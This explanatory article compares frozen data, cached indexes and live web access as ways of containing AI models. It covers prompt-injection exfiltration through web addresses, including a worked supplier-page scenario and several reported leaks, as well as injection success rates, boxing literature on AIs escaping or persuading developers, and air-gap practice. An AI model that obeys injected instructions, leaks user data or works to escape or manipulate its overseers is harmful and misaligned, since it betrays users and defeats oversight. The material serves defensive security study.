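# Frozen data versus live network access as a way to contain AI models

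## Degrees of connection, from trained weights alone to live web access

Containment, in computer security and AI safety, means limiting what an AI model can receive from, send to and change in the world outside the machines it runs on. One way to attempt it is to give the model a snapshot, or frozen corpus, which is a body of data copied at one date and not changed afterwards. The alternative is live access, which lets the model send requests to outside systems while a task is running. A snapshot is safer in several respects, but how much safer is harder to say, because an internet connection is only one of the routes by which a model can do harm, and because most working systems fall between fully sealed and fully open.

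### Models, tools and sandboxes

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. A training program runs the model over an enormous collection of text, compares its prediction of each next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which this text ends, and the model has no record of later events unless somebody supplies one. Every trained model therefore contains a compressed, imperfect snapshot of its training text. Answering from that snapshot alone, without search or documents, is called "closed-book" answering.

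A model by itself only produces text, and it needs tools to act on anything else. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) defines a tool as an executable program with a set of arguments, such as one that searches the web, sends an e-mail or runs a command. It uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent, in which a large language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The surrounding software, called the runtime, gives the model descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, along with stored information about the user's location. The model writes a request for the forecast. The runtime carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then asks for the figures to be put into a file. The loop ends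 when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit on steps.

In this loop, the runtime opens the connection, so an operator can block any connection the model requests. But the forecast arrives in the same stream of text as the user's instructions. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined mix trusted and untrusted material in this way. This makes prompt injection possible, in which instructions hidden in content a model reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes.

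A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which a model's code and tool calls run. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox for its coding agent, Codex. On a user's own machine, the operating system by default lets Codex's commands write only in the current project folder and blocks their network access. A separate policy determines when Codex must stop and ask a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts isolation along three axes: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the model can reach over the network. Choosing a snapshot over live access is mostly a decision about network reach. It doesn't fix flaws that would let code break out of the sandbox into the host.

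A sandbox can also contain revealing information, which an agent could send out through any open channel. AISI ran an agent called OpenClaw in an environment that at first had no external network access apart from internal proxies to language-model services, and asked it to explore. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research.

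### The ladder of connection

The least connected model has only its trained weights. For example, a person might run a downloaded model on a laptop with the network switched off and ask it to explain photosynthesis. During the task, the model receives only the question and outputs only the answer.

The next degree of connection adds a fixed local corpus. A hospital might copy its treatment guidelines and several thousand medical articles onto a server on 1 March, disconnect the server from all outside networks (an air gap), and let a model search the collection. The model can then use material that its training didn't cover, and the hospital can list every document the model can reach. If someone planted a misleading article before 1 March, the copy will still contain it.

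A cached index consists of copies of web pages that the operator stores and serves to the model in place of the live pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes one in which ChatGPT cannot retrieve a page that is missing from the company's index or cache, so the user has to supply the text or switch to live search. Such an index remains a snapshot only if the operator adds nothing to it. Codex searches a cache by default, and OpenAI (2026) reports in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that it limits its own staff's agents to cached search and requires approval before they contact unfamiliar sites. However, agents that developers build on OpenAI's platform search the live internet unless the developer selects the cached mode, according to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation. Knowing that a product has web search is therefore not enough to determine its degree of connection.

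A package mirror that fetches from outside is one step more connected than the cached index. Programmers build on packages, ready-made components that public registries distribute, and a coding agent can do little without them. A package mirror is a server inside the boundary that supplies them. If it works from a fixed store, it belongs in the same category as the hospital's corpus. If it fetches whatever the agent requests from outside the boundary, it is a live connection through an intermediary, although the agent makes the same request and gets the same package in either case. A list of permitted sites can serve the same need. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list of about 70 domains for the cloud version of Codex. Most are package registries and software projects, but the list also includes GitHub, where anyone with an account can publish.

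Codex's cloud version can also avoid the problem by installing what the task needs before the agent starts. Setup scripts do this with full internet access, and any passwords or keys they use are removed before the agent begins. The agent then works offline by default, but the packages still came from the live internet minutes earlier.

With live reading, the model can open the current versions of web pages. OpenAI's documentation includes an example from 10 September 2026 in which an agent with live search looked through NASA's website to find out why Mars appears red, then wrote a two-sentence answer about rusting iron minerals. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for developers describes a tool that can search, open a page and find text in a page. The model decides from the prompt whether to use these actions.

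The highest degree of connection is live access to both read and write. An agent with this access can send e-mail, change calendar entries, publish code or place orders. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw and similar agents already work across their users' files, e-mail, calendars and online accounts, and that people entrust them with tasks as consequential as stock trades.

The order of the middle levels is debatable. A cached index exposes the model to a far wider range of text by strangers than a package mirror does, but a fetching mirror sends requests to third parties, which a cached index need not do. This ranking reflects how much live contact a system has with the outside, which corresponds only roughly to how dangerous it is.

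### What a request to read sends out

A program that can only read live web pages can still send information out. To obtain a page, it must send the page's address to the computer that holds it, and the address can contain any data the program puts in it. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that maintains the internet's technical standards, classes GET, the ordinary request for a page, as "safe", and POST, the request that submits data, as potentially unsafe. "Safe" here means that the request does not ask the server to change anything, so a safe request can still reveal information. With GET, a query's input travels in the address; the draft proposes a new kind of query that would carry it in the body of the message.

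OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how a model can leak private data just by loading a web address. Websites routinely log the addresses that visitors request. If an attacker gets a model to load an address containing private data, the attacker can read the data in the logs, even if the model writes nothing sensitive in the conversation. The user may never notice, because the address can load in the background as an embanked image or a link preview. This is a form of exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of a protected system. Codex lets operators restrict its cloud agents to GET and two similar methods, which blocks the standard methods for changing things on outside systems, but the addresses the agents request can still contain private data.

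OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but found it insufficient, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one. Its safeguard instead checks the exact address against an index of public web addresses found by a separate crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent loads the page automatically. Otherwise the agent has to look elsewhere, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. OpenAI reasons that an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. This seems sound, but OpenAI states that the guarantee covers only quiet leaks through the address, not the trustworthiness of the page. The safeguard also reduces leaks without eliminating them, because the choice of page and the timing of the request still reveal a little to anyone who can observe them.

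With cached search, the search terms go to the operator of the index, and the owner of the original site learns nothing. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the containment boundary, the line that data and actions are not supposed to cross without permission. A ChatGPT customer has already entrusted the conversation to OpenAI, but for the hospital with its own server, sending search terms to an outside company's index would be a disclosure.

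### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who gives data to a service program that someone else wrote, and asked how to prevent the program from passing the data to anyone except the customer. Wrong answers would give the customer evidence that the program computes badly, but a leak would generally leave no sign.

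Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and other memory that the service can write to and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill, in which it could encode information. Covert channels are things nobody intended for communication, such as the load the service places on the machine. One of his examples shows that a program can leak information even if it is only allowed to read files. If the system locks a file while a program has it open, another program can detect the lock, so the first program can send a signal by opening the file.

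Lampson proposed that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. He judged the stricter rule of total isolation, which would forbid a confined program to call any other program, "quite impractical." A package mirror that fetches from outside on request is not confined, so it breaks Lampson's proposed rule unless the operator has good grounds to trust it. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, but agents of the OpenClaw type are designed to keep long-term memory across sessions.

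For covert channels, Lampson suggested letting the caller dictate how the program may affect them or, with less overhead, accepting some leakage and capping its rate. In his 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that a system can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel carries an "unreasonable performance penalty". From early on, the practical question was therefore how much leakage to tolerate to preserve performance.

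Lampson's untrusted program could steal data, and writers on advanced AI added the possibility that a program could also persuade people. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that controlling even this system presents considerable challenges. In Lampson's terms, its answers are a legitimate channel, and the system is useless without it. In 2016, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how to build a container in which researchers can safely study an AI with unknown motives. They warned that some goals would give a capable system reason to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its developers to do something dangerous. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) gave practical advice.

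*On Controllability of AI* (2020), a later paper, is more pessimistic and concludes that boxing is unlikely to succeed against powerful systems. It repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It also reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can solve the containment problem for every program. In rough outline, one can attach a harmful act to the end of any harmless program, so that the harm occurs only if the program finishes. A checker that always judged harm correctly would then also reveal whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every program.

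The result rules out only a perfect judge of all possible programs, and *On Controllability of AI* notes that it concerns arbitrary programs. It does not show that a particular model on a particular server will escape, and it has no bearing on how much risk an operator removes by disconnecting the model from the network. Assessing that reduction requires examining each way harm can arise and how a snapshot affects it.

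### Five paths and one sum

There are five such paths. Hostile content can come in while the model works, in a web page or a package. Data can go out. The model can act on outside systems, for instance by deleting records or sending money. An attacker can plant material in the training data, which corrupts the weights before any task begins. Harm can also come through the model's answers, when a person follows bad advice or gets competent help with something dangerous. The degrees of connection differ on the first three paths.

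| Rung | Outsiders' text reaching the model during the task | What leaves during the task, apart from the answer | Changes to outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | None | Nothing | None |
| Fixed local corpus | Whatever the corpus held on the copying date | Nothing | None |
| Cached index | Any page the operator has copied | Search terms, to the operator | None |
| Mirror that fetches from outside | Current packages and their documentation | Package names and versions | None intended |
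| Live reading | Any public page, as it stands now | Full addresses, to any site | Few, mostly side effects |
| Live reading and writing | Any public page, plus replies | Anything the tools can send | Whatever the accounts permit |

The table has no column for planted training data or harmful answers because both are possible at every degree of connection. Disconnecting a model does not change its weights, and people still read what it writes.

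A simple piece of accounting keeps the paths in proportion. For each path, let p be the probability that harm occurs by that path over some period, and h the size of the harm if it does. Total risk is the sum over the paths:

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Freezing the data multiplies each term by a retained fraction f, the part of that path's risk that survives. A fraction of 0 means that freezing closes the path completely, and 1 that it makes no difference. If w is a path's share of the original total, the share of the whole risk that remains is

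w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

As an invented example, suppose three paths carry 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk, and freezing the data leaves 10% of the risk on the first path, 80% on the second and all of it on the third. The remaining risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.49, or 49% of the original.

A team that tested only the first path would correctly report that freezing cut the risk there by 90%, but the total risk fell by 51%, leaving 49%. Closing the first path completely would reduce that only to 44%. Halving the fraction of risk that survives on the second path, from 0.8 to 0.4, would reduce it to 37%. A barrier cannot remove more than its path's original share of the total risk, and testing the barrier does not measure that share.

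The shares also vary between deployments. A public chatbot with no private documents has little to leak, so blocking exfiltration gains little, while for the hospital it may provide most of the benefit. Some fractions can exceed 1, because a frozen store of software stops receiving security fixes and a frozen set of medical guidelines goes out of date. When one incident involves two paths, as when a hostile web page causes a leak, the analyst has to count the harm only once in the sum. The fractions also depend on how attackers respond, as well as on engineering. An attacker who finds live pages closed may put the same effort into planting documents before the next copying date, which would lower one path's fraction and raise another's.

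## Cached pages versus live pages when the content is hostile

A prompt injection attack combines two separate risks, hostile content coming in and private data going out, because the attacker puts text in front of a model in order to extract data. A cached index stops the attack near its end, but most of the earlier steps remain possible.

### From a web page to a leak

Suppose an employee has an assistant that can browse the web and read her company's price files. She asks it to compare two suppliers. One supplier's website contains an instruction, in text too faint for people to notice, for AI assistants to look up their user's prices and include them in a request to an attacker's site. When the assistant opens the page, the model reads the instruction along with her question. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it opens the price file and requests a web address on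 the attacker's site with the prices written into it. The attacker reads the prices in that site's log, while the employee gets a normal-looking comparison.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the attack works because language models follow instructions in ordinary language, which makes them useful, but cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. He coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. He distinguishes prompt injection, where the victim is usually the user, from jailbreaking, where someone tries to persuade a model to break its own rules.

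The attacker doesn't need to choose that victim in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an e-mail with hidden instructions. An attacker who sends it to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it and follows the instructions.

With a cached index, the employee's assistant can look up stored copies of pages but cannot contact the attacker's site. If the supplier's page entered the index with the faint line in it, the model still reads the line, may still follow it and may still open the price file. It then has no browsing request in which to send the prices. The probability of a leak is a product of three factors, each conditional on the one before:

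P(leak) = P(model reads the text) × P(model follows it) × P(data has a way out)

As an invented example, suppose a model encounters hostile text in 2% of tasks, follows the text's instructions in 5% of those cases, and has a way to send data out in 80% of the cases where it follows them. Data would then leak in 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.8 of tasks, or 8 in 10,000. Suppose a cached index cuts the 80% to 2%, with the remaining risk coming from one connected app. Leaks would fall fortyfold, to 2 in 100,000 tasks. But the model would still follow the attacker's instructions in 1 task in 1,000, so the index would not reduce any harm that doesn't require sending data out.

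### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker, and removing any one prevents the leak. A public chatbot with no private documents has nothing private to leak, a model that reads only what its owner wrote sees no untrusted content, and the hospital's disconnected server can't send data out.

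A single tool can supply more than one of these conditions. An e-mail tool gives an agent private messages to read and lets any stranger write to the agent. Willison describes a GitHub connector that supplied all three, because it could read public bug reports, read private code and publish proposed changes. Users also combine tools from different makers, and he warns that vendors cannot protect them when they do.

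Most agents need private data and outside text to be useful, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to remove. The alternative is to filter hostile text. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security, he writes, 95% is "very much a failing grade". His suspicion is justified if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a filter that catches 99%, the chance is about the same after a hundred attempts. A blocked connection stays blocked however persuasive the text is. Willison had collected dozens of leaks in commercial products by June 2025, and he notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out.

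The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no private data but with permission to delete records or spend money can still do damage if it follows a stranger's instructions, and cached browsing doesn't remove that permission.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI built Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, around the third condition. It announced the mode for its enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans on 13 February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and began extending it to personal and self-serve business accounts on 4 June. The company recommends it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations and considers it unnecessary for most users.

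In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached content, and OpenAI states that browsing sends no live requests outside its own network. According to the help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself. Users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web, and it may not display images in ordinary answers. Images are restricted because an image's address can leak data just as a page's can.

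These restrictions are fixed rules, so they don't depend on a model recognising an attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed that design because a sufficiently devious attack can subvert an AI system that acts as judge. He also inferred that if some users need the mode, ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data from a determined attacker. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in its February announcement, where it writes that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features. It labels those features "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove the label from each one when the safeguards improve.

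OpenAI also says that, even in this mode, an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can change ChatGPT's behaviour or make an answer wrong. The company doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all leaks, since data may still escape through connected apps, an unforeseen combination of features or an undiscovered technique.

Two other design choices make the mode more convenient but weaken the boundary. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, and it doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works. This combination would break Lampson's rule that a confined program should keep nothing between calls, because material remembered in a restricted session could leave in an unrestricted one.

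An organisation can also adopt cached search without the rest of Lockdown Mode. OpenAI says this leaves most other ChatGPT features unchanged and does not determine which apps remain connected. An attacker then cannot get data out through browsing, but might still do so through a live connector.

### Codex and its search settings

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex, which has separate switches for web search and for network access by the commands it runs. By default, the agent can look up documentation in the cache, but its commands can't access the network.

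OpenAI says the cached default reduces exposure to injections from arbitrary live content, but it still tells developers to treat the results as untrusted. Choosing full access removes the sandbox and also makes search live unless the developer specifies otherwise. That one decision can therefore expose the agent to any page on the web and give its commands a way to send data out.

Codex also has a mode between cached and live access. Version 0.142.0 added it on 22 June 2026, according to Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search*, a post on an independent blog about Codex. Search queries run live, but the agent can open only addresses that OpenAI's server approves, and users cannot add to the approved set.

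| Codex search setting | Search queries | Pages the agent can open |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | None | None |
| Cached (default) | Go to OpenAI's stored index | None live; stored results only |
| Indexed | Run live | Addresses that OpenAI's server approves |
| Live | Run live | Any public page |

Vaughan rates the injection risk as minimal for cached search, low for indexed and high for live. The order is plausible, but the ratings are his own judgement and he reports no measurements. He also describes cached content as sanitised before the agent sees it, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's warning that cached pages can contain malicious instructions. He acknowledges that the short extracts in search results can carry an injection even when the agent never opens the page.

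The indexed mode restores part of the data-leak risk that the cache removed, because a live query is an outgoing message and can carry data. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a September 2025 case in which hidden text in a document could make Notion's AI agent send out customer data through its search tool.

OpenAI staff cannot override the cached-search setting on their own agents, but a second AI agent reviews many of the other requests to go beyond the sandbox. It can approve those it considers low-risk, or riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. The sample configuration that OpenAI published in May 2026 automatically allows connections to the company's sites and a Microsoft login service, and blocks a public text-sharing site.

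Human approval is not obviously a stronger safeguard. Willison quotes an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that the automatic checks in Claude Code, its own coding agent, would have blocked 89% of those actions. That figure comes from the company that sells the checks, and they would still have let 11% through. But the low refusal rate among testers suggests that people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

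OpenAI's example for the cloud version of Codex shows why network access for commands matters as much as search. A user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the report contains an instruction that makes Codex send details of the latest code change to a stranger's server. Keeping the agent offline after setup, which is the default, would prevent this, but a cached index would not, because the data leaves through a command.

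### What a stored copy takes from the attacker

An attacker who controls a live page can change it at any time. The site's log shows when a model visits, and the attacker can watch how the model responds and rewrite the text before the next visit. A stored copy stays as it was when the crawler collected it, so the attacker cannot revise it in the middle of a user's task. The attacker also gets no record of when a model reads the copy.

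A live site can also give different visitors different pages. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Anthropic's Claude assistant, in which a site showed hostile text only to Claude's page-fetching tool. The tool could still follow links on pages it had fetched, and the sequence of those requests leaked the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links. A cached index would have stopped this attack in two ways, because the site could not have recognised Claude's visit or received its requests.

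Stored copies also let an operator scan a page before serving it and, after discovering an attack, delete one copy to protect everyone who uses the index. A live page may return new text on each visit.

These advantages shrink as the index is refreshed more often. OpenAI may update some pages quickly and promises no schedule, so a cached page stays fixed only until the crawler's next visit. An attacker can revise a page and wait for the next crawl, so trial and error is slower but still possible. A site that recognises the crawler can also show it content that human visitors don't see. Offline search results may omit the time of capture, which makes it harder to establish later what the page contained when the model read it.

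A cache does not stop anyone with an account from testing an attack's wording on a public model before publishing it. If a model reliably follows the finished text, the attacker doesn't need to revise it, and the cached copy will deliver it to every user whose search returns that page. The protection from freezing pages therefore depends on how well attacks written in advance work when the attacker cannot adjust them during the task.

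### How often injections succeed

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 helps to compare cached and live pages with hostile content because it gives separate figures for several kinds of attacker. Those figures are one version old because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

The least flexible attacks come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and model developers. Gray Swan took the benchmark's 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions, selecting ones that worked on many models. An attack counts as successful if it causes harm such as leaking private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and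 4.8%.

Other developers' models did worse on the same benchmark. The strongest, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The comparison leaves out models that contestants had targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look weaker than its rivals.

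The card's other tests allow more preparation. All the figures below are for Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the last column include an automatic check of material from tools before the model acts on it.

| Test | What the attacker could adapt to | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing: 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | An older model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | 0% |
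| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | The same scenarios, on earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | The same scenarios, with longer and more varied training | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by its screen: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | The test scenarios themselves | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |

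The browsing test comes closest to a frozen hostile page. Its attacks were developed against one model, and Anthropic then replayed them on later ones. A few still worked, so text planted in an index today could work on a model released next year. With the full safeguards on, none of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one succeeded against the earlier Fable 5.

In the coding tests, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trained the first version against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. It trained the second version for longer and on more diverse attacks. Against Opus 5, this raised the success rate from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Better preparation can therefore make an attacker far more successful, and a cache doesn't prevent that preparation. But both versions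 practised on the test scenarios themselves. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The 91% is better read as a stress-test result than as a forecast for an ordinary web page.

The Fable 5.1 coding figures also combine results from two models. When a safety filter flags a request as related to hacking, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an operator who knows only the product's name may not know which model is reading the page. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Those requests accounted for every successful attack, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Dividing the overall success rate of 56.87% by 64% implies that roughly nine in ten attacks on the older model worked.

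Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would have been almost certain, so attacks evidently worked easily in some scenarios and never in others. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed against the same model.

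Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in July 2026, and the result was more encouraging. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts, spread over 72 scenarios, succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic checks on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Many of them shared a scenario, so the real uncertainty is wider. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that the checks could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

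Newer models do not always resist injections better than older ones. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, analysed Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer restrictions. Simula concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable regressions.

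All these tests measure whether hostile text changes what a model does, which is mainly the middle factor in the probability of a leak. None compares the same attack on cached and live pages, so the case for caching rests on engineering instead: a request that never leaves cannot deliver data to the attacker. Caching removes less risk in absolute terms for the best-protected systems, where the middle factor is already small, but it still works when the model fails to resist the attack.

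### Harms that need no live page

The simplest harm a hostile cached page can still cause is a wrong answer. If the faint line on the supplier's website tells assistants to recommend that supplier, the employee may sign a bad contract even though no data has left her company. An injected page can also make the model distort a summary or leave out a warning, and the user sees only the finished text. An attacker can get similar results by planting documents in a private collection that a model searches.

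A model limited to cached pages can also leak data through its answers. Willison counts a link that the user clicks as a possible leak, because the address may contain private data. The cache limits what the model can request, but the user's browser makes this request.

Even if a coding agent stays offline, it might follow a malicious instruction in a cached page and add an unsafe component to a program. That program may later run on a company's servers with full network access. OpenAI lists malware and vulnerabilities among the risks of giving Codex internet access and advises users to always review its work. That advice applies to cached search too, since the user allows the finished code to leave the contained environment.

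Connected apps remain the most direct route for private data. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, and administrators decide what stays available. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps. It also advises against enabling actions that write or send something through a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the effect. Reading from a trusted app is less risky because it changes nothing, but it supplies the private data that an attacker wants. OpenAI rates even a stored index of company documents as medium risk because it can still expose sensitive information, although it reduces outgoing requests.

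It is hard to know who can see the effects of an agent's actions. Willison describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Only the user reads those messages, but they could load images from outside sites, so opening one could leak the user's files. In January he had described a similar failure in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which could contact only a list of approved sites. One of those was Anthropic's own service, and researchers showed that an attacker could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account there. In both cases the data left through a connection that the operator had chosen to allow.

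## How air-gapped networks are run

Military and intelligence networks avoid risky connections by having no standing link to the outside, and a frozen corpus borrows from this practice. People on these networks still need to move files in and out, so running one largely means controlling those few transfers.

### What counts as an air gap

The US Committee on National Security Systems (2015) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data "only manually, under human control". The wording comes from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which gives the example of a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Data can therefore cross an air gap if somebody carries it, but a cable over which a program copies files every night ends the gap, even if the files are harmless.

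Unlike an air-gapped network, a firewalled network is still physically connected to the outside. A firewall inspects traffic and passes whatever its rules allow, so the protection depends on the rules being written correctly. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites a 2019 case in which a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One exposed the account information of 80,000 users. Segmentation, which divides a network into zones with rules about what may pass between them, has the same weakness.

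Wireless links complicate the definition of an air gap. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group that sets rules for issuing website certificates, discussed adding "or wirelessly" to it. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, wanted a stricter test, in which the separation could be defeated only by physical tampering that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable where there should be none. By that test, a laptop with its Wi-Fi switched off in the settings has no air gap, because software, including an AI agent that controls the laptop, can turn the Wi-Fi back on.

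The air gap also has to cover the whole network. If one machine inside has an outside connection, perhaps to a supplier that services it remotely, every machine that can reach it is indirectly connected to the outside too.

### A file on its way in

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes detailed rules for data transfers. Its *Data transfers* (2026) contains the current requirements, and its older guide, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), explains the techniques. Together they show how a typical file is transferred.

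Suppose an engineer on a SECRET network needs a revised equipment manual, a PDF on the manufacturer's website. She files a request stating what the file is, where it comes from and why she needs it, and a person responsible for transfers approves it. A colleague then downloads the manual on an internet-connected machine that has no link to the SECRET network. If the manufacturer publishes the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, he can compare it with the hash of his copy. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, though the manufacturer's original could still contain malware.

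Next he scans the file for malicious code and for active content, meaning parts of a document that run by themselves, as the Australian rules require. Antivirus software compares the file with known threats, and an isolated computer called a detonation chamber can open it and record what it does. A file that fails a check goes into quarantine until a reviewer decides whether to release it.

The Australian Signals Directorate considers it more effective, where possible, to neutralise a file than to try to detect what is wrong with it. Software can take the file apart, discard whatever doesn't fit the specification for its file type, and build a clean version, or it can convert the file to another format. The aim is to change the underlying data while keeping the meaning.

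That aim suits defending against malware, which usually depends on a file's exact structure, but prompt injection depends on the meaning of the text. If the manual contains a sentence telling AI assistants to leave out a safety warning, a perfect conversion will preserve that sentence. Converting the manual to plain text might expose a sentence written in invisible type, if a reviewer reads the whole document. These procedures therefore protect the computer well, but give much less protection to an AI model that reads the converted files.

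The rebuilt file has a new hash, which the colleague records so that staff on the other side can confirm the same file arrived. The file then crosses on a disk or through a one-way device. The log should show who authorised the transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how. Organisations must verify these logs in full at least monthly for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, and in part for others.

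Logiq, which sells such services, describes the result as a repeatable way to make a decision, apply controls and keep evidence, but acknowledges that such a route doesn't make every transfer safe. The disk itself is a weak point. The Directorate considers that passing removable media between two systems effectively bridges the gap for a time, and may give an attacker a foothold if there is no extra filtering and record-keeping. Attackers and insiders have crossed real air gaps this way.

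### A file on its way out

If the engineer wants to send the manufacturer a fault report that she wrote on the SECRET network, scanning it is not enough. A trustworthy source, meaning a person or service that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised for the task, must review the report and sign it digitally. At the point of export, staff check that the report's protective markings permit release, validate the signature and search all the text for keywords. As with imports, a file that fails is quarantined, and the transfer is logged.

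Operators of air-gapped networks usually restrict exports more tightly than imports, because a secret cannot be recalled once an adversary has read it. If staff find a malicious file inside the network, they can delete it and rebuild the affected machines, and the network's isolation leaves the file no easy way to send anything back to its author.

Outgoing data is also harder to check than incoming data. A malware scanner can draw on earlier malware, but an insider can hide a message in an ordinary document in an effectively unlimited number of ways. Keyword searches alone won't stop a deliberate leaker, who can avoid the keywords. The Australian Signals Directorate concludes that a system handling complex files is unlikely to eliminate leaks and can only reduce how much information a hidden channel carries. Lampson similarly advised in 1973 capping the rate of a leak that cannot be closed.

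The Directorate warns that human reviewers, too, are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. A confined AI model could easily produce hundreds of pages a day, so an operator who relies on staff to read everything before release would be using them where they are least reliable.

Operators of industrial plants are often more concerned with what enters the network than with what leaves it. A power station's temperature readings may be of little value to an outsider, while a false command sent to its turbines could injure people. The operator may therefore let data out fairly freely but restrict what comes in.

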